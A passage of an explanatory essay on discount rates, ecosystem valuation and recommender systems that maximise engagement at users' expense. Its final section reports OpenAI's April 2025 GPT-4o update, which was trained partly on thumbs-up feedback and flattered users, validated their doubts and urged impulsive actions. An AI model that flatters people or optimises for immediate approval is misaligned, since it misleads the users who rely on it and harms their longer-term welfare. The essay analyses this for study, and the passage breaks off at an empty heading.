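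The result depends on the rate persisting from year to year. If each year's rate were an independent draw with equal odds of 1% and 7%, good and bad years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would be 3.9% at every horizon. How fast official rates should fall therefore depends partly on whether periods of low growth have historically lasted.

Freeman and Groom examined British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found too little variation and persistence in the raw data to justify much of a decline in the discount rate. The possibility that the economy will settle into a long period of slower growth justifies a larger one. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century, which alone would lower the rate by about 0.6 percentage points if η is 1.25. They estimate that the rate should fall by 0.75 points over a hundred years, a gentler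 decline than HM Treasury had been using.

A planner can use a falling schedule of discount rates without making unstable plans, provided it updates the probabilities it assigns to future growth as it learns. If ten years of evidence suggest that growth is permanently low, changing the plan is a sensible response to that evidence, unlike the reversals that come from restarting the same schedule every year.

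### Official rates in late 2026

Britain has just changed its discount rate. HM Treasury's previous rate of 3.5% was the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (η of 1 times growth of 2%) and 1% for catastrophic and similar risks. The growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999. By 2025 several users of the rules had raised concerns about the approach, which led to HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026).

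Freeman and Groom lower the assumed growth rate to 1.5% and raise η to 1.25. With δ still at 0.5% and the half-point deduction for rare disasters, the Ramsey rule gives 1.875%. They treat that as one piece of evidence and settle on 2% after comparing it with the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, foreign guidance and their own survey. They then add 1 percentage point, for a total of 3%, because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and the money is needed least.

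The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut to 3% in the November 2026 Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and the government will now review the rate every five years. The earlier wetland calculations therefore use the old rate of 3.5%.

At a flat 3% discount rate, the town would still drain the wetland, but Freeman and Groom recommend lowering the rate to 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. Each rate applies only to the years in its own band, so a benefit in year 40 is discounted by 3% for each of the first thirty years and 2.5% for each of the next ten. If the 2.25% rate continued indefinitely, draining the wetland would be worth 74.4 million and keeping it 73.4 million, so a small error in the crop forecast would reverse the result. For effects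 beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom recommend that analysts assess welfare directly, because tiny changes in the assumptions can then change the result.

Economists' recommendations are a little lower than the British headline rate. *Discounting Disentangled*, a 2018 survey of about 200 experts by Moritz Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Frikk Nesje, found a median recommendation of 2% for long-term public projects, and more than three-quarters of the experts considered that figure acceptable. Their most common choice for δ was zero. The 2026 survey, which covered a wider range of stakeholders, also pointed to about 2% before any allowance for risk and showed strong support for declining rates. The two surveys aren't fully independent evidence for Freeman and Groom's figure, since the two economists worked on both.

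American policy has moved the other way. The White House budget office sets the discount rates for federal regulations in Circular A-4. The 2003 version used 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on private investment. The 7% rate was based on what money could have earned in private business, an approach HM Treasury also followed until 2003. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with 2%. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the new version also used lower rates for later effects, falling from 2% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s and early 2170s.

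Experts disagreed about the revision. One of its nine peer reviewers wrote, in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, that most of the nine thought fundamental parts of it were ill-advised, including the new discount rate. Other comments on the draft praised its economics. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 soon revoked the 2023 version and reinstated the 2003 one, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental data group EDGI. If the decision about the town's wetland were federal, the 2023 circular would have favoured keeping the wetland, but both of the reinstated rates would favour draining it.

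OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses only a 7% rate for its accounts under that order. In its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a continuing cost of $200 million that first applies in 2027 enters the accounts as $163 million. OIRA argues that a high rate favours neither costs nor savings, because the cost of one rule may come before or after the savings from another. That may be fair for compliance costs, but it would be a poor defence of using 7% for the wetland, where the gains from draining always come first.

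### What a tonne of carbon dioxide costs

The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the damage that emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do. Because much of the damage comes late, the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 at $120 using a near-term discount rate of 2.5%, $190 using 2% and $340 using 1.5%. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the working group that produced the federal government's shared estimates and withdrew those estimates.

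The German Environment Agency, the Umweltbundesamt, publishes two values for the cost of a tonne of emissions and says that the difference between them is ethical. Its *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* recommends 990 euros for a tonne emitted in 2025 if present and future welfare count equally, and 345 euros if δ is 1%. Analysts should use one value and test their result with the other, because a measure that avoids a tonne of emissions for 600 euros is worth its cost only at the higher value. The gap remains for a tonne emitted in 2050, for which the agency's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026) gives 1,240 and 485 euros.

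Both values come from an adapted version of GIVE, a model that projects growth and emissions, then warming and sea levels, then damage in money. Because the model calculates growth, the agency cannot give a single discount rate for either value. It fixes δ, and ηg varies with the projected growth.

The agency also adjusts for differences in income between countries, for the same reason that the Ramsey rule adjusts for changes in income over time. A storm that destroys a poor family's house may harm them severely even if the loss in euros is small. The German values therefore treat all damage as if it fell on people with German incomes, which is one reason they aren't directly comparable with the American ones.

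The German Environment Agency's *Climate action pays off* puts the worldwide damage from Germany's 2024 emissions at 647 billion euros, using the equal-weight value. Scaling by the ratio of the two carbon dioxide values suggests roughly 225 billion euros with δ at 1%, though the true figure would be somewhat higher because methane does its damage sooner.

Even the higher value is probably too low. The model covers agriculture, deaths from heat, energy use in buildings and rising seas, but leaves out or only partly counts biodiversity, extreme weather, migration, conflict and climate tipping points. The agency thinks including such effects would probably raise the estimates at least tenfold. If so, the missing damage affects the value more than the choice of δ, which changes it by a factor of about three.

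## Ecological effects: scarcity and irreversible loss

Every calculation so far has valued the wetland's flood protection and fish at 2 million a year forever. That assumption may not hold if the town gets richer. Residents may buy more phones, meals and cars each decade, but they will still have one wetland, and people usually give up more for something as it becomes scarcer relative to other goods.

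The Ramsey rule's allowance for growth suits produced goods, but it doesn't suit wetlands if there will be no more of them in fifty years than there are today. An analyst who applies the same discount rate to both without ever raising the yearly value of wetlands will undervalue them.

### Two goods, two discount rates

*Discounting and Relative Prices* (Hoel and Sterner, 2006) divides consumption into produced goods, C, and environmental quality, E. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily people accept one in place of the other. If environmental quality were for sale and its relative price rose by 1%, people would buy σ% less of it relative to produced goods.

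When σ is constant, the quantity of produced goods that people would give up for a little more environmental quality is proportional to (C/E)^(1/σ). Suppose produced goods double and the wetland stays the same. The wetland's relative value then quadruples if σ is 0.5, doubles if σ is 1 and rises by 41% if σ is 2. As a yearly rate, this is

p = (g_C − g_E)/σ

Here p is the yearly rise in nature's relative value, and g_C and g_E are the growth rates of produced goods and of environmental quality. If σ is 0.5 and produced goods grow by 2.5% a year while environmental quality stays constant, nature's relative value rises by 5% a year.

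An analyst can raise the value by p each year and discount it at the usual rate r, or hold the value constant and discount it at roughly r − p. The second method is called dual discounting because each good has its own rate. *Losing the environment* (2016) explains that each rate depends on how much people consume of both goods. The Umweltbundesamt describes a consensus that most environmental impacts need a lower rate, while Freeman and Groom would adjust the yearly value. The two methods give the same result if analysts apply them correctly, but using both would count scarcity twice.

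Dual discounting also changes the rate on produced goods, because the value of an extra phone may depend on the state of nature. In one of Hoel and Sterner's examples, δ is 1%, η is 1.5 and environmental quality initially makes up a tenth of the value of everything people consume. The ordinary Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 4.75%. With two goods, the rate on produced goods starts at 4.9%, and subtracting the 5% rise in nature's value leaves a rate of −0.1% for the environment. An environmental loss a few years away therefore counts for slightly more than the same loss today.

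Suppose that incomes grow by 1.5% a year, as Freeman and Groom assume, that σ is 1, and that the wetland stays in its present condition. The value of its services then rises by 1.5% a year. If the first payment is still 2 million, keeping the wetland is worth 2/(r − 0.015) million.

| Discount rate | Draining (millions) | Keeping, constant value | Keeping, value rising 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
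| 2% | 81.8 | 100 | 400 |
| 3% | 74.4 | 66.7 | 133.3 |
| 3.5% | 71.1 | 57.1 | 100 |
| about 4.6% | 64.5 | 43.5 | 64.5 |
| 5.5% | 59.8 | 36.4 | 50 |

The break-even discount rate rises from about 2.6% to about 4.6%, so the town should now keep the wetland at both the old and the new British rate, though not at Nordhaus's 5.5%. At 3%, a much smaller adjustment would have been enough, because keeping the wetland is the better choice once the value of its services rises by more than about 0.3% a year. At discount rates of 1.5% or less, the total is infinite, so the analyst needs a time horizon or an allowance for extinction risk to get a usable figure.

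### How fast does nature's value rise?

In *An Even Sterner Review* (2008), Sterner and Persson added this effect to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They kept a high δ, which started at 3% and slowly fell, and assumed that people get a tenth of their welfare from environmental goods. With σ at 0.5, the model's best policy held carbon dioxide to about 450 parts per million in 2100, roughly what Stern's low δ implied. Without rising relative prices, the figure was over 600. This result depends on the value of σ, which they assumed for illustration. When they raised it to 1, the effect almost vanished.

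*Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) estimated σ from surveys that asked people what they would pay for environmental improvements. In the standard model, 1/σ equals the income elasticity of willingness to pay (ξ), the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by 1%. Across 735 pairs of income and willingness to pay from 396 studies, ξ was 0.59, which puts σ at about 1.7. Between 1993 and 2016, world output per person grew by 1.82% a year while ecosystem services shrank by an estimated 1.01% a year. Combined with the estimate of ξ, these rates imply that the relative value of ecosystem services rises by about 1.7% a year. The estimate for forests is lower, at 1.3%, mainly because forest area has fallen slowly.

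Measured substitutability is therefore much higher than Sterner and Persson assumed, and gives little support to their most striking result. The wetland result still holds, because the break-even rate remains above the official British rates. If ξ is 0.59, incomes grow by 1.5% a year and the wetland stays as it is, the value of its services rises by 0.9% a year and the break-even rate is about 3.8%.

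The estimate is rough, partly because most of the surveys covered small local projects, which are a poor guide to how people would value the loss of a whole ecosystem. An average also hides the services that are hardest to replace, and Sterner and Persson point out that these will make up a growing share of total value as they become scarcer. The figure for ecological decline is a simple average of five indicators, whose declines range from 0.11% a year for forest area to 2.84% a year for the Living Planet Index, which tracks wild vertebrate populations.

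The initial 2 million may also be too low. *Losing the environment* opens with an observation by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that the rate at which people exchange two goods can depend on which one they are giving up. If residents would pay 2 million a year to create a wetland but would want 4 million to part with the one they have, 4 million seems the more appropriate figure for deciding whether to drain it.

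*Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues, 2024) proposes that official appraisals set ξ at 1 by default, so that the value of an unchanged ecosystem rises in line with income. This is a compromise between survey estimates of about 0.4 to 0.8 and values of up to 2 that some experts use. Freeman and Groom are among the paper's sixteen authors, so the proposal isn't independent support for their advice to the Treasury. With income growth and the discount rate both at 2%, the rule raises the present value of a century of services from an unchanged ecosystem by 131%. The increase is more than 1,200% for an ecosystem declining as fast as the Living Planet Index, so an appraisal needs a forecast of the ecosystem's condition as much as a discount rate.

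### Keeping the choice open

The town can drain the wetland later but can't easily restore it once drained, a difference that rising values don't capture. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently the French economist Claude Henry, showed that this difference gives preservation extra value when people expect to learn more about what they might lose.

Suppose the wetland provides 2 million a year for ten years, then either 1 million or 3 million a year, with equal odds, depending on whether floods get worse. The town will know which by year 10. To isolate the effect of learning, this example leaves out rising values and uses a 3% discount rate. The average benefit is still 2 million a year. Based on averages, draining is worth 74.4 million and keeping the wetland is worth 66.7 million, so the town should drain it.

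But the town could also wait ten years before deciding. If the wetland turns out to provide 3 million a year, keeping it will be worth 100 million and the town will keep it. If it provides only 1 million, keeping it will be worth 33.3 million and the town will drain it for 74.4 million. The average of 100 and 74.4 is 87.2 million, which is worth 64.9 million today. The first ten years of flood protection and fish add 17.1 million. Waiting is therefore worth 81.9 million, more than draining now.

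If the town had to commit today to draining in year 10, whatever it learned in the meantime, waiting would be worth only 72.4 million. The difference of 9.5 million is the option value, which economists also call quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk, because the calculation just averages the amounts of money. Henry concluded that analysts who replace an uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

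Lowering the discount rate can't replace this calculation. Suppose draining yielded 2.1 million a year forever instead of 5 million for twenty years. If the town couldn't learn anything, draining would be better at every discount rate, because 2.1 million is more than the wetland's average in every year. With the same chance to learn, waiting is better at any rate below about 18%. A lower discount rate gives more weight to everything that comes later, including the permanent gains from draining, whereas option value favours only the choice the town can still reverse.

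Option value depends on what the town could learn and do. It is zero if nobody will know any more in ten years, or if the town could restore the wetland cheaply. It can also count against environmental spending. A flood wall is hard to remove too, so a town that will soon have better flood forecasts has some reason to delay building one. Planning software can leave out option value altogether if it compares fixed sequences of actions using average forecasts. It can score "wait, then decide" only if its builders let later actions depend on what it observes.

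### When a price isn't enough

All of these methods still put a price on the wetland, so a profitable enough crop could justify draining it. Supporters of weak sustainability accept this because they think each generation should pass on enough capital in total, and that machines, buildings and knowledge can make up for lost ecosystems. Supporters of strong sustainability hold that some natural capital has no adequate replacement, so each generation has to preserve that capital no matter how much it could gain by using it up.

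Part of this dispute is about σ. In Hoel and Sterner's model, if σ is above 1, enough economic growth can make up for any decline in nature. If σ is below 1 and nature keeps declining, welfare must eventually fall however fast the economy grows. The survey estimate of 1.7 seems to favour weak sustainability, but only if answers about small changes also hold for huge ones. Sterner and Persson give the example of food. Farming makes up only a small share of world output, so losing 1% of the harvest would barely reduce the total. Losing the whole harvest, however, would cost far more than farming's present share.

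Drupp and colleagues show how to allow for a minimum that people can't do without, written Ē:

p = ξ × (g_C − g_E × E/(E − Ē))

With their estimates for the other terms, nature's value rises by 2.3% a year when the ecosystem service is at twice the minimum, Ē, and by 7.6% a year when it is 10% above it. The rate grows without bound as the service shrinks toward Ē, so the price acts increasingly like a limit. This only helps if someone knows where the minimum is. For instance, a planner that learns a harvest policy for a fishery may have to cause a collapse to find out how small the stock can safely get.

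Setting a limit with a safety margin removes the need for an exact price near such a threshold. The best-known global examples are the planetary boundaries that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009 for nine processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater use. These boundaries are estimates of where the risk of severe change starts to rise. Applying them to a town requires first dividing the global limits among countries and places.

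Suppose one species of fish lives only in this wetland, and residents would pay 100,000 a year to keep it, rising by 1.5% a year. At a 3.5% discount rate, the fish adds 5 million to the value of keeping the wetland. On the weak view, the town may drain the wetland if the crops are worth more than the fish and the other services together, provided it invests enough of the proceeds. But the 5 million reflects what present residents know, like and can afford, and their grandchildren, who may value the fish more, could not bring it back with any amount of money.

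A strict limit protects the fish, but it would also forbid draining the wetland to stop an epidemic that would kill hundreds of people. The town could add an exception for emergencies, but that would concede that some gains can outweigh an extinction. The town would then be giving the fish's survival very heavy weight rather than setting an absolute limit.

Putting a price on a loss works better than forbidding it when the loss is small and replaceable. Suppose the town wants to build a clinic on half a hectare of common reeds and can establish an equivalent reed bed next door for 50,000. It should add that to the cost of the clinic and build the clinic if it is still worthwhile. A rule against losing any reeds would block the clinic even though the town could replace them.

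*Bringing the economics of biodiversity into policy and decision-making* (2026) combines the two approaches by setting targets for biodiversity and pricing losses at the cost of meeting those targets. Where one part of nature can't replace another, each can have its own target. Losing woodland might then require new woodland, and harming a species at risk might require helping that same species. A developer who harmed an abundant species might be allowed to help a different one that is at risk. If a fish lives only in the wetland being destroyed, nothing can offset its loss, so there is no restoration cost to charge and the target works as a limit. A planner can treat that limit as a constraint only if someone has told it that the fish is irreplaceable.

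### Animals and ecosystems in themselves

So far the fish has counted only because residents would pay to keep it. Owe and Baum argue in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* that some nonhumans also have intrinsic value, meaning they matter for their own sake. Their main reason is that the traits that seem to make human lives matter, such as feeling pleasure and pain or striving to live and flourish, also occur in other species. They accept that a human may count for more than a spider, but disagree with each other about which nonhumans have intrinsic value.

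Owe and Baum also reviewed 82 publications on AI and sustainability that they found through Google Scholar in September 2021. In 56, only humans had intrinsic value, in 10, nonhumans had it too, and 16 were unclear. The counts are approximate because they read many of the publications only in part. The field has also grown much larger since then.

One objection is that an ecosystem has no point of view, so nothing can go well or badly for it. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests. On his view, the herons and the individual fish count, but the wetland and the fish species do not. Protecting an ecosystem can also conflict with protecting individual animals, since saving a wetland may mean killing thousands of invasive animals. Owe and Baum leave open which nonhumans matter, so their argument can't be used to decide such a case.

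Another objection is that valuing nature for its own sake would rarely change a decision. The philosopher Bryan Norton has argued that people who care only about humans, but look far enough ahead, will mostly support the same policies as people who value nature for its own sake. Owe and Baum agree that both groups have reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions. But they reply that some species could disappear with little effect on human welfare, so the decision to protect those species depends on whether nature is valued for its own sake.

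Owe and Baum's position may give less reason to protect the wetland than it first appears. They also give equal weight to all future times, and they expect the Earth to become uninhabitable in about a billion years. Only a technological civilisation could carry other species beyond that date, so they would judge environmental threats mainly by whether they endanger human civilisation, and draining one wetland doesn't endanger it.

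A system that counts only human benefit can still include the pleasure residents take in herons, or the satisfaction of knowing a rare fish exists. It leaves out animals that nobody knows or cares about, and whatever the herons suffer when they lose their feeding grounds. It also assigns a higher value to the same heron beside a rich town than a poor one, because richer residents can pay more for it.

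Counting the herons for their own sake would also affect discounting. A heron's life is no less good for the heron when the townspeople get richer, so, as with health, only δ should apply to its welfare. On Freeman and Groom's figures for η and growth, the money value of a constant amount of heron welfare would therefore rise by about 1.9% a year.

The hardest objection in practice is that herons can't tell us what their lives are worth, so any figure will be a guess. The town can make some progress without one by calculating how much the herons would have to be worth to justify keeping the wetland. If the flood protection and fish stay worth 2 million a year and the discount rate is 3%, keeping the wetland falls short by 7.7 million. The herons would have to be worth about 230,000 a year to close that gap, or about 87,000 in the first year if their value then rises by 1.9% a year.

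## A user's own later welfare

People can say what is good for them, but what someone picks at midnight often differs from what she would have picked that afternoon, and a feed trained on clicks learns only from the midnight choice. If she watches one more episode, she is also the one who is tired at work the next day. The conflict is therefore between her own present and later interests, as it is for a thirty-year-old choosing between more money until fifty and less money until eighty.

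### Present bias

Behavioural economists usually describe this conflict with the formula that Phelps and Pollak first wrote for generations. It adds one number, β (beta), to ordinary discounting:

V = u₀ + β × [u₁/(1 + δ) + u₂/(1 + δ)² + …]

u₀ is a person's welfare now, u₁ is her welfare tomorrow, and so on. If β is 1, this is exponential discounting. If β is less than 1, all later welfare loses the same extra share of its weight, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years. δ makes almost no difference over a day or two, so the examples leave it out.

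Suppose β is 0.7, and watching an episode gives a viewer 3 units of pleasure tonight but causes 4 units of harm tomorrow through lost sleep and a bad morning. Tonight she compares 3 with 0.7 × 4, which is 2.8, and watches. If she had chosen a day ahead, both the pleasure and the harm would have been in the future, so she would have compared 0.7 × 3, which is 2.1, with 2.8 and declined.

Suppose an episode gives a user 3 units of benefit tonight and 4 units of harm tomorrow, but she counts the harm as only 2.8 when deciding whether to watch. She clicks because the episode seems worth 0.2 to her. She would also click on an episode that gave her 0.2 units of benefit and did no harm the next day. The first episode leaves her 1 unit worse off and the second leaves her 0.2 better off, but a system that predicts clicks will rank them equally. If it shows her the first kind every night for a year,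 she will click every time and end up 365 units worse off.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way with films. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) cites a study by Milkman and colleagues that found a gap between what customers of the DVD rental service Quickflix put in their rental queues and the order in which they watched the films.

### When longer sessions mean less welfare

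A company can exploit present bias without meaning to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but has to infer what is good for them from what they do. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

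Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as controlled by two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. If it does, the user continues automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2's interest survives each item with probability q. Items are worth v on average while that interest lasts, and nothing afterward. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

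System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. She then wants to leave but can't until system 1 lets go, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each costing her W. So

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If expected welfare is negative, the user foresees this with system 2 and never opens the app. The table shows four feeds, with v = 3 and W = 1.

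| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 20 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 40 |
| More moreish | 0.91 | 0.90 | 20 | 10 |
| As moreish as she will put up with | 0.95 | 0.90 | 30 | 0 |

Making the feed more interesting doubles both the length of her sessions and her welfare, while making it more moreish also doubles session length but halves her welfare. A platform that sees only session length can't tell which change it has made. If it can adjust only moreishness and keeps increasing it as long as sessions get longer, it will end up in the last row, where she gets nothing from the feed. If it then makes the feed slightly more moreish, she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why heavy users sometimes go "cold turkey".

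Some moreishness can be good for her, because items that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with q at 0.9. Her welfare then peaks at about 25, when p is about 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. As sessions get longer than that, her welfare falls, and it is zero again at about 40 items, the longest sessions she will accept.

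Engagement can also mislead when system 1 plays no part. Someone who wants to mend a tap might watch two short videos worth 11 each, for a total welfare of 20 after subtracting 1 per video for her time. If the platform offers her a rambling series instead, she might watch ten videos worth 2 each and end up with 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than another available feed, it must either be more moreish than the best one or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. Maximising engagement therefore does little harm if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything on it is about equally valuable, but few large platforms meet those conditions.

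The model also shows that the same remedy can raise welfare in one feed and lower it in another. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten, at random, with a reminder to take a break. The reminder has no value and no pull, and it doesn't change system 2's interest. In the moreish feed in the third row, sessions shrink from 20 items to about 16 and welfare rises from 10 to about 14. In the original feed, the same reminders lower welfare from 20 to about 19.

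### What she would be doing instead

Kleinberg and colleagues give the user's alternative a fixed value W, but Anwar and colleagues let it vary, which can reverse the recommendation. Anwar and colleagues score every option on enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user chooses the option with the highest weighted average of the two. In their simulations, the weight on enrichment was typically about 0.25, and the table applies that weight to invented scores.

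| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Online gambling | −5 | 7 | 4 |
| Revising for an exam | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

If she would otherwise gamble, the documentary is a bad recommendation, because she will ignore it and gamble. The science show keeps her from gambling and gives her 5. If she would otherwise revise, the science show draws her away from revising and leaves her 4 worse off. The platform should then recommend nothing, or the documentary, which she will turn down. Adding an item can also do harm. If the feed offers cat videos beside the science show, she picks the cat videos and gets 2 instead of 5.

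Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, after accounting for the user's likely alternative. They tested this policy on 1,000 simulated users with 250 items, and it beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, pure enrichment and pure temptation. When the alternatives off the platform were worse than the content on it, the click-based recommender also beat the ratings-based one, but only because it kept users away from those alternatives.

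These simulated users behave exactly as the model assumes people do, so it is unsurprising that the policy designed for them won. A test on real film ratings from the website MovieLens had the same weakness, because the site has no record of which films it offered to whom and Anwar and colleagues had to simulate that part. A real platform would also need to know what its users would otherwise be doing. Anwar and colleagues suggest brief surveys, but a platform that earns money from attention has little reason to ask users whether their time would be better spent elsewhere.

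*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* applies a similar idea to outings, where a bad suggestion also wastes the journey. Its simulated recommender makes no suggestion when a trip is too likely to leave the traveller worse off, or when she would probably have found something much better herself. Both rules did better than ordinary rankings in almost every variation the researchers tried. But the second rule did slightly worse than an ordinary ranking when they doubled the recommender's uncertainty about its users, which makes it harder to judge when to withhold a suggestion.

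### Clicks, return visits, satisfaction and wellbeing

People often use "long-term value" for several different goals that a platform can pursue beyond clicks. Suppose a viewer watches three episodes in a row, comes back the next night, gives the series five stars, and sleeps badly all month. Her clicks, return visits and stated satisfaction all look excellent. Only a measure of wellbeing, such as regular questions about her sleep and mood, would pick up the problem.

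The rewards that Pinterest added to its feed in 2026 aim at return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how the company's researchers chose them. They studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked for behaviour that came before a change to at least three days a week. About 4% of these people made that change. After the researchers allowed for how much each person had been shown, glancing at many different topics was linked to a lower chance of the change, although it had first seemed to be linked to a higher one. Saving images and following one image to related ones remained linked to a higher chance.

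Pinterest now rewards a recommendation for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, with a discount factor γ for each later event. Because γ applies only to events within a session, the reward gives no weight to next month, though it is described as long-term. Pinterest also penalises images that people open and abandon almost at once. The first version of the penalty set the threshold at one second for all users. This improved the home feed's overall figures, but less active users began to come back less often. Pinterest fixed this by halving the threshold for those users.

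The company tested these changes on 1.5% of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks at a time. Rewarding downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. The revised penalty raised total time spent by 0.35%, and people hid or reported fewer items, which is the closest these results come to evidence about satisfaction. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people may spend more time on a feed because it is better or because it is harder to stop using. Pinterest calls a chain of related images a "rabbit hole", the same phrase that YouTube users used to complain about hours lost to mediocre videos in research cited by Anwar and colleagues.

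The Netflix study has a similar gap. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* uses data on two million American subscribers and about 7,000 titles to estimate how viewing would change if Netflix replaced its recommender. Viewing would fall by 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% with random recommendations. The study makes no precise claim about welfare, but the researchers, most of them Netflix employees, think that higher retention should partly reflect greater welfare.

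Retention is better evidence of welfare than a click, because someone deciding whether to renew a subscription is less tempted by the next cliffhanger than someone deciding whether to press play. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so a return visit shows that the user expects to gain something, but not how much. She would return to a feed whether she expected to gain 40 from it or 1. Real people also open apps out of habit, or because their friends are there. And a service can lose a customer because it worked, as when someone learns enough Spanish to stop taking lessons.

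### What happened when researchers asked users

The best evidence in this area on what users say they want comes from Twitter, now X. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

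Tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the plain chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27) but also a little happier (0.12). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people very slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the ranking that increased engagement was clearly not the one people said they preferred for political tweets.

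Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the answers. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal and people didn't see more from their own side.

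Nobody used this timeline, which only reordered tweets that participants had already read, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of those tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The survey recorded how they felt moments after reading a tweet, and those feelings may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over two weeks to three months. A ranking can also change what people choose to post, but this effect is slower and that study couldn't detect it.

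Researchers can also test whether a platform is good for people by getting some of them to stop using it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite Tromholt's work from 2016 and a 2022 study by Allcott and colleagues as evidence that people induced to stay off social media don't seem less happy, and that some seem happier. This fits the general worry about engagement but is hard to reconcile with their own model. In that model, a user with a far-sighted system 2 would already have quit any platform that made her worse off, so keeping her away could only reduce her welfare. If some people really are happier without social media, either they misjudge what it does to them or they stay because everyone else does. These results also concern giving up a whole service, so they provide little evidence of what a better ranking would achieve.

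### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chat assistants can also learn from hasty approval. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 2 May OpenAI had withdrawn the update and published two explanations.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If a user asks whether she should quit her job to sell candles, she may well give an enthusiastic reply a thumbs-up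 long before she learns whether the candles will sell.

OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness. The company tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how much they used ChatGPT. All of these measure how well people like a reply soon after they get it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but OpenAI went ahead because the results with users were good.

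The case doesn't prove that the buttons alone were to blame. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, which would address the problem of relying on immediate reactions. But satisfaction isn't the same as welfare, since someone can stay satisfied for years with an assistant that always agrees with her.

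### Regret and surveys can mislead too

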